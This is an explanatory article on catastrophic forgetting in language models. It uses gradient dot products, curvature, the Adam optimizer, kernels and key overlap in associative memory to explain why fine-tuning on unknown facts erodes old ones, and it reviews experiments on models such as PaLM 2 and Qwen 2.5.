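# Why fine-tuning a language model on new facts disturbs its old knowledge: conflict between old and new gradients

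## How a language model holds facts, and what fine-tuning on new ones does to them

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Companies and researchers use it to teach a model a task, a style of answering or new information. When the text contains facts the model does not know, the model often starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, including questions about subjects that do not appear in the new text. Much of the literature calls these wrong answers hallucinations, while some recent work treats them as forgetting. They occur largely because the training step changes weights that old and new facts share.

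### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It answers questions the same way. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A trained model should give a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added to the text, to "Darwin". Saying that a model holds a fact means little more than that it ranks the right tokens above all others when given the question.

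The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted some text. For each token in the text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the token is "France" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1.

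The gradient is the list of numbers saying how the loss changes as each weight changes. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. If the slope for some weight is −2 and η is 0.01, the step raises that weight by 0.02. Training then repeats the procedure on the next batch of examples, usually making several passes, called epochs, through the whole training set.

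The update rule uses only the loss on the current batch, so a step may raise or lower the probability of the answer to a question outside the batch. During the original training on vast amounts of varied text, if one batch damaged a fact, a later batch would eventually repair it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set doesn't repair such damage unless the set also includes the old facts or something close to them.

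### One set of weights for many facts

A language model uses the same weights to compute the answers to many different questions, so changing those weights to teach it one fact can also change its answers about others. A database stores each fact in its own row, which can be edited without affecting the rest.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use a simplified picture that makes the sharing visible. The model turns the subject of a question, say Milan, into an internal vector, its key. Each possible answer, say Italy, has a vector too, its output direction. The store is a single grid of weights W, built by adding up one term per fact:

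W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

where k is a key and u an output direction. To answer a question about subject x, the model multiplies W by the key of x and measures how far the result points along each answer's direction. That gives every answer a score, and the highest score wins. Multiplied out, the score of answer y for subject x is

score(y, x) = Σ [u(y) · u(y′)] × [k(x′) · k(x)]

with the sum running over all stored facts x′ → y′. The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular.

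Every stored fact therefore contributes to every score. If all the keys were perpendicular, the terms from other subjects would vanish and each fact would in effect have its own slot. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular keys, and a useful model has to hold facts about far more subjects than that, so keys overlap. Suppose a store holds two facts, Milan → Italy and Athens → Greece. All vectors have length 1, the two keys have a dot product of 0.3, and the two answers are perpendicular. For Milan, the store gives Italy a score of 1 and Greece a score of 0.3, which comes entirely from the overlap between the Milan and Athens keys. The difference of 0.7 is the margin of the Milan fact. The answer stays right until some change to the weights reduces that margin to zero.

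A real transformer stores facts across several layers and components. Kaplan and colleagues offer the single grid as a description of how the whole network behaves, useful for predicting which facts will be damaged more than others but not the exact amount of damage.

Researchers have known since 1989 that storing old and new learning in the same weights is risky. That year, McCloskey and Cohen described what is now called catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old learning during new training. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts one of their experiments, in which a small network learned to answer every sum involving the number one correctly and was then trained on sums involving two. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 20 percent within five rounds of the new training and to zero within fifteen.

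### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Language models that learn new facts lose old ones gradually and only in part, which makes the loss hard to measure. An experimenter first needs to find out which facts the model knew before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by asking the model each question many times, and most later work has adopted their method.

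They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata using templates such as "Where is X located?" and "Who founded X?". Each template corresponds to one relation between a subject and an answer. For every question they wrote ten prompts, each opening with four randomly chosen question-answer pairs of the same relation to show the model the format. Prompting does not change the weights, so the test teaches the model nothing lasting. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 answers generated by sampling tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. This gave 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows.

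| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

The model, Google's PaLM 2-S, always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. It never placed Benedict in Hubbard County.

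The sorting is somewhat noisy. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and when they inspected 100 answers that had failed the match, ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The model might also be able to produce an "unknown" fact under a prompt nobody tried. Still, the label is a good predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning. Accuracy on unknown questions held out of training never rose above 3.2 percent, so fine-tuning did not reveal a large number of facts that the prompts had missed.

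After labeling the facts, they fine-tuned the model on training sets of a fixed size and varied the proportion of unknown facts. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so no new fact contradicted an old one or even concerned the same person or place.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its performance got worse as it learned them. When training stopped at the best accuracy on a separate development set, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no damage. After 50 epochs, it had learned all the examples. A model trained only on unknown facts then answered 55.8 percent of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from 95.6 percent at the early stop. For a model trained just as long on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy fell only from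 98.7 to 98.4 percent.

A larger share of unknown facts also means fewer known ones, which might have explained the decline by itself. So Gekhman and colleagues repeated the runs after removing the unknown examples without replacing them. After long training, the smaller sets gave better accuracy. According to a linear fit across all runs, which accounted for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy, learning as many unknown examples as there are examples in the whole training set would lower test accuracy by 8.3 points, and learning the same number of known ones would raise it by 7.3. The effects on seven relations absent from training were smaller, about 3 points, but in the same direction, so learning where places are located, for example, can make a model worse at answering questions about founders.

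### The effect in current open models

Those results all came from one model. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on openly available models, chiefly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and simplified it by dropping the two middle categories. They fine-tuned on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown question-answer pairs together, covering four relations: the country of a place, the capital of a country, the language of a work and the country of origin of a work. They measured forgetting by testing accuracy on a separate group of HighlyKnown facts left out of the fine-tuning.

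In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the format, which was a short answer to a bare question. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the known training pairs, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93 percent. As the model then learned the unknown pairs, held-out accuracy fell to 78 percent, levelling off when few of those pairs were left to learn. By the end, the model answered 94.6 percent of the once-unknown training questions correctly.

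In a control run without the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed high throughout and finished at 95.8 percent. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), showed the same pattern but lost somewhat less accuracy. Their accuracy was about 85 to 86 percent with the unknown facts and 95 to 97 percent without them.

In the mixed run, the known training facts and the held-out facts belonged to the same category and the same four relations, and the model answered both reliably at the start. At the end, it scored 99 percent on the known training facts and 78 percent on the held-out facts. Training had kept repeating the known training facts, which repaired any damage the new facts did to them.

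The model did worse on facts it held loosely. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked held-out MaybeKnown facts, and the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on these fell from about 64 to 43 percent. This fits the picture of the store, in which a small change is enough to lose a fact with a thin margin.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on some of these people and kept the others back as unknown. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about the known people, except that all the questions about one attribute, such as field of study, concerned unknown people. On test people whose details the model had learned earlier, accuracy for that attribute dropped by more than half. Accuracy on the other three attributes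 fell too, though by less. Because the experimenters controlled which people the model had learned about, errors in using prompts to sort known facts from unknown ones cannot explain the effect.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) provides more indirect evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000 unknown facts through LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. As the number of new facts grew, accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into false answers. But TruthfulQA tests resistance to misconceptions as well as memory, and the tuned model had also become more likely to answer when it should have declined, so forgotten facts may not explain the whole drop.

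### What the known-only control leaves open

In the control experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the model kept its old facts when it was fine-tuned on thousands of questions it could already answer, in the same format and at the same learning rate. The forgetting therefore comes from something about learning question-answer pairs the model doesn't already know, not from fine-tuning itself.

From this comparison alone, we can't tell whether new facts in particular disturb old knowledge or whether any long run of large updates would, because removing the new facts also reduces the number and size of the updates. The training set is half as large, so each epoch has half as many steps. And once the model predicts the known answers with near certainty, their loss and gradient are close to zero, so a known-only run soon stops moving the weights very far.

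Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model that answers a question about an old fact wrongly may have lost the fact altogether or may still encode it. They count both cases together. In this literature, "forgetting" usually means the fall in accuracy in either case.

Researchers disagree mainly about the mechanism. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training teaches the model to produce answers it has no basis for, and that it goes on doing so elsewhere. If so, any unknown facts should do about the same harm. A second explanation is that the model has limited room, so new facts displace old ones as it fills up. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of facts added. A third is interference, in which an update for one subject also affects subjects with similar keys, but not others.

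Another result from Dang and colleagues counts against the explanation that the model simply runs out of room. They replaced a small part of one attribute's facts with unknown ones, and either kept the attribute's remaining known facts in training or removed them. Accuracy fell gradually when the known facts were kept and steeply when they were removed, though the number of new facts was the same. This fits both the habit and interference explanations, since known examples could either reinforce well-founded answers or repair the shared weights. Kaplan and colleagues favor interference, mainly because in experiments with invented place names, the damage depended on how closely the new names resembled real ones.

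## The gradient rule for when a new fact helps or harms an old one

A single training step on a new fact also lowers the loss on an old fact if the two facts' gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in broadly opposite directions. This rule is an approximation, and it is least reliable for facts the model already knows well, which are the facts this section is about.

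### From a small step to a dot product

Write g_old for the gradient of the loss on an old fact and g_new for the gradient of the loss on a new one. Each entry of g_old is a slope. Moving one weight by a small amount changes the old loss by about the slope times that amount, and when many weights move at once, the small effects add up:

change in old loss ≈ g_old · (change in weights)

This is the start of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope there, then its curvature, and so on. A step of plain gradient descent on the new fact changes the weights by −η g_new. Putting that into the formula gives

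change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The same calculation for the new fact's own loss gives −η (g_new · g_new). A vector's dot product with itself is a sum of squares, so this change is never positive, and a small enough step always helps the new fact. The same step can still raise the old fact's loss. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) derived both results in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* for questions a model had yet to learn and questions it had mastered, then tested the rule on real models.

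In a model with two weights, where g_old = (1, −2), g_new = (1, 2) and η = 0.1, the dot product is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −3, so the old loss rises by about 0.3.

| Weight | Old slope | New slope | Change in weight | Effect on old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second | −2 | 2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The two facts' gradients have the same sign for the first weight, so moving it helps both facts. The gradients have opposite signs for the second weight, and the harm to the old fact there is four times as large as the benefit from the first. Yang and colleagues call weights of the first kind collaborative and weights of the second kind conflicting. In a real model, the total is a sum over billions of such products, so large effects in both directions may mostly cancel and leave a modest overall conflict.

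Effects can also cancel within a batch. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so its effect on an old fact is the average of the effects each example would have had alone. If the gradients of nine new facts each have a dot product of 1 with an old fact's gradient and a tenth has −12, the average is −0.3 and the old fact's loss rises, although nine of the ten would have lowered it. Averaging over old facts can hide harm in the same way. When a new fact's gradient has a dot product of zero with the average gradient of a set of old facts, half of those old facts may still get worse.

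### Angle, length and the step the optimizer takes

Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between two gradients instead of their dot product. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In the example, each gradient has length √5, so the cosine is −3/5, or −0.6. If the old gradient were a hundred times shorter, at (0.01, −0.02), the cosine would still be −0.6, but the old loss would rise by only 0.003. The cosine therefore shows whether two facts conflict, but the dot product is needed to tell how much damage the conflict does in one step. Yang and colleagues use "gradient similarity" for the dot product, while other papers use it for the cosine.

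All of this assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam. This optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients and rescales it separately for each weight, so weights with small slopes move about as far as weights with large ones. The general formula still holds, but the change in weights is no longer −η g_new, so we have to compare the old gradient with Adam's update instead.

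Training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent can reverse whether a new fact helps or harms an old one. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) describes early training with Adam at a small learning rate by a simpler rule, in which every weight moves by the same amount η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the old fact's gradient is (3, −1) and the new fact's is (1, 4). Their dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict, and plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 would raise the old loss by 0.1. The sign-based step instead lowers both weights by 0.1, which changes the old loss by −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the old fact benefits despite the conflict.

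The running average can make a step harm an old fact even when the current batch would help it, because part of each update comes from earlier batches. Suppose the old gradient is again (1, −2) and the current batch has the gradient (1, 0), which would help the old fact a little. If the average from earlier batches is (1, 2), and the optimizer gives that average a weight of 0.9 and the current gradient a weight of 0.1, the step goes against (1, 1.8). The dot product of (1, 1.8) with the old gradient is −2.6, so with η = 0.1 and no rescaling, the old loss rises by 0.26.

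*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) reports this pattern in language models from three families, trained on one text-classification task after another. The current gradient could protect an old behavior while the accumulated history damaged it. The damage from the history varied over training mainly because the history's direction rotated relative to the old task's gradient, which turned much more slowly. The paper also splits the old task's loss into two parts: the total probability the model gives to that task's set of answers, and how well it tells those answers apart. The total probability fell in every run, but the model usually became better at telling the answers apart. A rising loss on the old task may therefore mean that the model has moved probability towards the new task's answers, rather than that it has confused the old answers with one another.

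### Transfer and interference

The terms for these two outcomes, transfer and interference, come from continual learning, the study of models that learn from a changing stream of data. *Learning to Learn Without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines them for any two examples at a given moment in training. Transfer occurs when the dot product of the two examples' gradients is positive, and interference when it is negative.

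The definition is symmetric because the order of terms in a dot product doesn't matter. If a small step on the new fact raises the old loss by 0.3, then an equal step on the old fact, taken from the same weights, would raise the new loss by 0.3. Earlier work had mostly studied how new learning affects old knowledge. Riemer and colleagues also wanted to prepare models for later learning, and they warned that protecting old knowledge by reducing weight sharing sacrifices the transfer between facts along with the interference. Two facts that use entirely separate weights have a dot product of zero, so they can neither interfere with nor help each other.

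With Adam, the symmetry breaks down. In the example with gradients (3, −1) and (1, 4), the sign-based step on the new fact lowered the old loss by 0.2. A sign-based step on the old fact lowers the first weight by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which raises the new loss by −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. Training on one fact can therefore help a second fact even when training on the second harms the first. The 2018 definitions are exact only for plain gradient descent, which Riemer and colleagues assumed.

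### When the model has already mastered the old fact

The experiments in the previous section showed that fine-tuning on new facts can disturb even old facts that the model knows well. The first-order rule alone does not explain this. When the model answers an old fact with near certainty, g_old is close to zero, so the rule predicts almost no change whatever the new fact is.

What the rule leaves out is curvature. The next term of the Taylor expansion gives

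change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + (η²/2) g_newᵀ H_old g_new

H_old is the Hessian of the old loss, a square table with one row and one column per weight. Each entry is how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. The product g_newᵀ H_old g_new measures how sharply the old loss curves upwards in the direction that training on the new fact moves the weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the full Hessian would have more than two billion billion entries, so researchers compute only its products with particular directions.

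If g_new stays at (1, 2) and η at 0.1, but the old gradient shrinks to (0.01, −0.02), the first-order term is only 0.003. If the rows of H_old are (2, 1) and (1, 6), then H_old times g_new is (4, 13), and the dot product of that with g_new is 30. The second-order term is then 0.005 × 30 = 0.15, so nearly all the damage comes from curvature. The balance depends heavily on step size, however. With η at 0.001, the first-order term falls to 0.00003 and the second-order term to 0.000015, so the slope matters more again.

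*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) considers the limiting case where training on the old task has reached a minimum of its loss. The first-order term is then zero, so all forgetting comes from curvature and higher-order terms. The paper writes the second-order term as half the squared length of the total weight change, times the average curvature of the old loss over random directions, times an alignment factor. This factor is the curvature along the actual update divided by the random average. In the two-weight example, the average is 4 and the curvature along the update is 6, so the factor is 1.5. A much larger factor would mean that new learning had moved the weights in a direction the old task is unusually sensitive to.

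For a single fact, though, even the second-order formula can badly understate the danger, because the curvature shrinks along with the slope. Consider a question with only two possible answers, and let m be the margin of the right one. The loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the margin is about 4.6, and both the slope and the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin are only about 0.01 in size. An update that wipes out the margin entirely raises the loss by 0.68, but the first two terms of the expansion account for just 0.15 of this. The loss stays nearly flat while the margin drains away and rises steeply only when most of it has gone. One remedy is to apply the first-order rule to the margin itself, whose gradient does not fade as the model becomes certain. (The loss on a large body of old text is a different case. Its average gradient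 may be zero because individual examples pull in opposite directions, and then plenty of curvature can remain.)

How much the curvature matters in practice is less clear. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models pretrained into flatter regions of the loss forget less when they learn new material, as the second-order term would suggest. It also cautions that fine-tuning may move the weights so far that terms above second order dominate. But *A Step Towards Forgetting* tracked the old loss along the whole of each update and found that the slope at the start already determined most of the large increases.

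These results can be reconciled because training on a new fact moves the weights away from the old fact's minimum. Suppose the old gradient is exactly zero, H_old is as above, and the new fact moves the weights in the same direction for ten steps with η = 0.01. The total movement equals that of one step with η = 0.1, and the old loss again rises by 0.15. But after the first step, the old gradient is no longer zero, and it points against the new one. Over the ten steps, the first-order terms contribute 0.135 of the rise and the second-order terms 0.015. Most of the rise is therefore attributed to gradient conflict when the gradients are measured again at each step, whereas all of it is attributed to curvature when they are measured only at the starting point.

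### Adding the effects over a training run

Since both gradients change as training goes on, a single dot product at the start says little about the end of a long run. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, track the sum instead. Their cumulative gradient alignment takes the dot product of the old task's gradient and the current task's gradient at every step, multiplies it by that step's learning rate, adds up the results and averages over the randomness of training:

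alignment = sum over steps of η × (g_old · g_new)

A positive total means that the two tasks have agreed on balance, and a negative one that they have interfered. Zheng and colleagues prove that for plain gradient descent on randomly drawn examples, the expected rise in the loss on the old training examples is at most

−alignment + (βM²/2) × (sum over steps of η²)

Here M is the greatest length any example's gradient can have, and β limits how quickly a gradient can change as the weights move. The second part replaces the actual curvature with its worst possible value, so the formula gives an upper limit on forgetting, and the actual amount may be lower. It still shows how much the learning rate matters. Over a thousand steps at a constant rate of 0.1, the squares of the learning rates add up to 10. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.1/2, 0.1/3, 0.1/4 and so on with each step,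 the sum stays below 0.02 however long training lasts.

They then measured the alignment in an image classifier, AlexNet, as it learned ten groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes one after another. They computed the old gradients on samples from the earlier groups that were set aside for this purpose. With a constant learning rate, the alignment was large and positive, especially for the earliest groups, so the first-order terms alone predicted improvement on the old classes. Yet the constant rate generally produced more forgetting than decaying rates did. When the rate kept falling across all ten groups, the measured change in old loss was much closer to the change predicted from the alignment, and the two rose and fell together from group to group.

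The sum of dot products predicts the change well when steps are small, but with large steps it can get even the direction wrong. The experiment used images and a small network, and it doesn't establish the learning rate at which the prediction would become unreliable for a language model.

### Prediction error, similarity and sensitivity

A dot product over billions of weights shows whether a new fact helps or harms an old one, but not why. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which includes joint work with Danica Sutherland, breaks the dot product into three factors that are easier to interpret.

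The derivation uses the fact that a language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is simply the prediction error: the model's probabilities minus a list that has 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Write J for the table of how much each score changes as each weight changes. By the chain rule, a fact's gradient is Jᵀ times its prediction error, and the dot product becomes

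g_old · g_new = (old error)ᵀ × (J_old J_newᵀ) × (new error)

The middle factor, J_old J_newᵀ, is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which Ren calls K. It measures the similarity of two inputs by how much the weight changes that move the model's scores for one also move its scores for the other. Its rows and columns correspond to tokens, so it also shows how raising the score of one answer to the new question affects the score of each answer to the old one.

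Ren states the result for the log-probabilities of all the possible answers to the old question:

change in old log-probabilities ≈ −η A K G

G is the prediction error on the new fact, which drives the update. K determines how much that error changes the scores for the old question. A, the sensitivity of the old output, converts those score changes into changes in log-probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to 1, A subtracts from each score's change the average change across all answers, weighted by their current probabilities.

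Suppose there are three possible answers, Italy, Greece and Spain, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for Milan. The new fact is that an invented town is in Greece, and for that town the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Let K be 0.3 for each answer paired with itself and zero otherwise, as in the single-grid store when two keys have an overlap of 0.3 and the answers are perpendicular. A step on the new fact with η = 0.1 has these effects.

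| Answer | Prediction error on the new town | Change in score for Milan | Change in log-probability for Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.6 | −0.018 | −0.0054 |
| Greece | −0.8 | +0.024 | +0.0366 |
| Spain | 0.2 | −0.006 | +0.0066 |

The loss on the Milan fact rises by 0.0054, while Italy's margin over Greece falls by 0.042, about eight times as much. If the model had started out giving Italy a probability of 0.99 and the others 0.005 each, the loss would have risen by only 0.00027, but the margin would have fallen by the same 0.042. The sensitivity factor therefore makes the loss understate the damage to a well-known fact.

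Whether a new fact helps or harms an old one depends on how K combines with the two prediction errors, not on similarity alone. If the invented town had been in Italy, the same K of 0.3 would have lowered the loss on Milan by 0.0036. Ren uses the overall size of K to gauge how strongly two inputs affect each other, but that size doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

The factor G shrinks as the model learns its training set, so the push weakens too, regardless of the similarity. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses this to bound the harm from one step. Provided the model's scores stay within a fixed range, the log-probability of any old answer can change by at most a constant times η√(batch loss), plus another constant times η² × (batch loss). For the same η, a batch with a hundredth of the loss makes the first term ten times smaller. Like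 the ceiling on cumulative forgetting, this bound limits the size of the change but doesn't determine whether it helps or harms the old answer.

When an answer has several tokens, the model predicts each one during fine-tuning from the question and the correct tokens before it, so each token has its own prediction error. The effect on each token of the old answer is therefore a sum over all the tokens of the new answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids this sum by studying only the first token. This loses little for short factual answers, since the first token often determines which answer follows.

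Ren applied the decomposition to models of 410 million to 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies. As the models learned the reply to one prompt, they also gave steadily more probability to replies that belonged to other prompts in the training set. Ren offers this as a possible cause of one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material it learned for another. The training example for the prompt and the example the reply came from both affect the probability of such a reply, and the second has a stronger effect when the two prompts are similar. The replies came from conversations, not tests of factual knowledge, so applying the result to facts is an inference from the mathematics.

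### How far the linear picture holds

Results built on the first-order rule assume that the model's outputs change roughly linearly with small weight changes. Malladi and colleagues separate this into two conditions. Under linearization, each step changes the outputs by about the amount calculated from the current gradient. Under fixed features, the gradients of the outputs also stay about the same as before fine-tuning. If both hold, a researcher could compute K once, before fine-tuning, and use it to work out how the outputs change throughout. If only linearization holds, the rule still works for each step, but the researcher has to recompute K as the weights change.

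Malladi and colleagues tested the stronger picture, in which the kernel stays fixed, on 14 language tasks with small training sets. The fixed kernel often described fine-tuning well when a sensible prompt presented the task as a blank for the model to fill in, but it performed poorly without such a prompt. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task, so its prediction errors are small and its weights need not move far.

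In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured directly how far fine-tuning departs from linearity. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, and compared its predictions with those of a linear approximation built around the starting weights. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. When the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, the divergence was 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their starting values reduced it to 0.14 with no real loss of accuracy, and a penalty five times stronger reduced it to 0.11 but lowered accuracy by five points. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the divergence was much larger,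 at 0.54, and even the strongest penalty only reduced it to 0.32. A very weak penalty on that task kept the weights closer to their starting values but left the predictions slightly further from the linear ones, so distance in weights is an imperfect guide to linearity.

Ren relies on a weaker assumption than fixed features. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the size of K changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. For example, learning a 4 kept affecting the model's answers for 9s more than for 0s. If the same is true of facts in a language model, similarities measured before fine-tuning could still predict which old facts are most at risk, even where the predicted amount of damage is wrong.

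The stronger, fixed-kernel version is hard to justify for fine-tuning on unknown facts. The model starts with large prediction errors on the answers it has to learn, which breaks the assumption behind Malladi and colleagues' argument, and it may need dozens of passes through the data to learn them. The dot product of two gradients still reliably predicts the effect of the next small step, as long as it uses the current gradients and the optimizer's actual update.

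## How similar subjects and answers make updates collide

In the simplified store, where one grid of weights holds every fact, the similarity factor in the gradient rule splits into how much the two subjects' keys overlap and how the two answers relate. Kaplan and colleagues used this split to predict which old facts new ones will damage. They tested the prediction with invented places, some with names similar to real ones and some with random identifiers.

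### What one new fact writes into the store

The store W is a sum of answer-key products. Kohonen defined this kind of memory in 1972, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). One training step on a new fact adds another product of the same form.

Because the gradient with respect to the scores is the prediction error, a step of plain gradient descent changes the store by

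ΔW = η (u_new − ū_new) k_newᵀ

Here u_new is the output direction of the new answer, and ū_new is the average of all answers' output directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for the new subject. The step adds the right answer and removes some of what the model would have guessed. The change is rank-one because every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector, the new subject's key.

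The model reads its old facts from the same grid. Multiplying ΔW by an old subject's key gives the effect on the score of any answer y to the old question:

change in score of y = η [u(y) · (u_new − ū_new)] × [k_new · k_old]

The old subject appears only in the second bracket, the key overlap. The first bracket, the answer side, determines how hard the new fact pushes each answer up or down, and the overlap determines how much of that push reaches a particular old fact. The two facts' gradients split in the same way:

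g_old · g_new = [(u_old − ū_old) · (u_new − ū_new)] × [k_old · k_new]

The gradients for an old and a new fact can conflict only if their keys overlap, meaning they aren't perpendicular. The answers then determine whether learning the new fact helps or harms the old one.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on invented places, all in Greece. The output directions are perpendicular and have length 1, η is 0.5, and the model initially gives Greece and Italy equal probability for each new place. Each new fact then raises Greece's score for Milan, relative to Italy's, by 0.5 times the key overlap. Suppose Italy's score for Milan starts 2 above Greece's. If the new places have an overlap of 0.7 with Milan, each fact reduces this margin by 0.35, and after six facts the model places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is only 0.05, each fact reduces the margin by 0.025, so it lasts for about 80 facts.

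The example takes one large step per fact and assumes that every step pushes equally hard. In practice, the new places also overlap with one another, so after the first few steps the model already favours Greece for the remaining places, and later steps push less hard.

### Overlap as the price of capacity

Perpendicular keys would prevent this interference but limit the store to d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that a grid with d rows and d columns can store close to d² facts if the keys and output directions are random and therefore overlap slightly. For d = 1,000, this raises the capacity from a thousand facts to about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

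The larger figure is possible because the model only has to rank the right answer first, so slight interference between facts does no harm. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) considers the stricter task of recovering the stored vector itself, where interference limits the store to roughly d pairs. The proof by Nichani and colleagues also assumes that no two subjects share an answer. Facts that match places to countries break this assumption, because many places are in the same country, and the capacity may then be as low as d.

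### Why varied answers partly cancel

Fine-tuning sets rarely give every subject the same answer. Suppose we assign each new place to Greece or Italy by coin toss. Training on a Greek place raises Greece relative to Italy as the answer for Milan, as before, and training on an Italian place lowers it by the same amount, so most of these changes cancel. The net change behaves like a random walk, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of new places.

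| Key overlap with Milan | Push per new fact | Facts that use up a margin of 2, all in Greece | Facts before the typical random total reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 6 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 80 | 6,400 |

The random total is as likely to favor Italy as Greece. Even after training on 33 facts with an overlap of 0.7, the model would lose only about one in six old facts with Milan's margin.

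With many possible countries, most new facts concern neither Greece nor Italy. Training on them still changes the scores for Milan a little, because a real model's output directions aren't exactly perpendicular. In d dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. Training on a new place in Norway therefore moves Greece's and Italy's scores for Milan slightly up or down.

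Kaplan and colleagues split the total change in a score into its average over random output directions and a fluctuation around that average. Under their assumptions, the average stays within a fixed limit however many facts the model learns, and each new fact's effect shrinks as the model learns to predict its answer. The fluctuation has no such fixed limit, and its typical size is at most a constant times η√(S/d), where S is the sum of the new facts' squared key overlaps with the old fact.

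Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, reached a similar result for a small two-layer network. Training on a new fact adds that fact's error to every old fact's internal vector, in proportion to how much the two facts' keys overlap. They model each key as a part that all subjects share plus a part specific to one subject. The overlaps between the specific parts vary in sign, so their contributions add up like a random walk. The shared part can move all the old facts' vectors in the same direction, though later training sometimes reverses this shift.

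The model forgets an old fact when some rival answer gains more than the margin. Kaplan and colleagues treat the fluctuation as a bell curve, which gives

probability of forgetting ≈ g( margin / (η√(S/d)) )

where g is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the learning rate and with the summed squared overlap, and decrease as the margin or the dimension grows. Since S adds up squares, doubling the overlap does as much harm as quadrupling the number of new facts. Going from an overlap of 0.05 to one of 0.7 is equivalent to multiplying the number of facts by 196.

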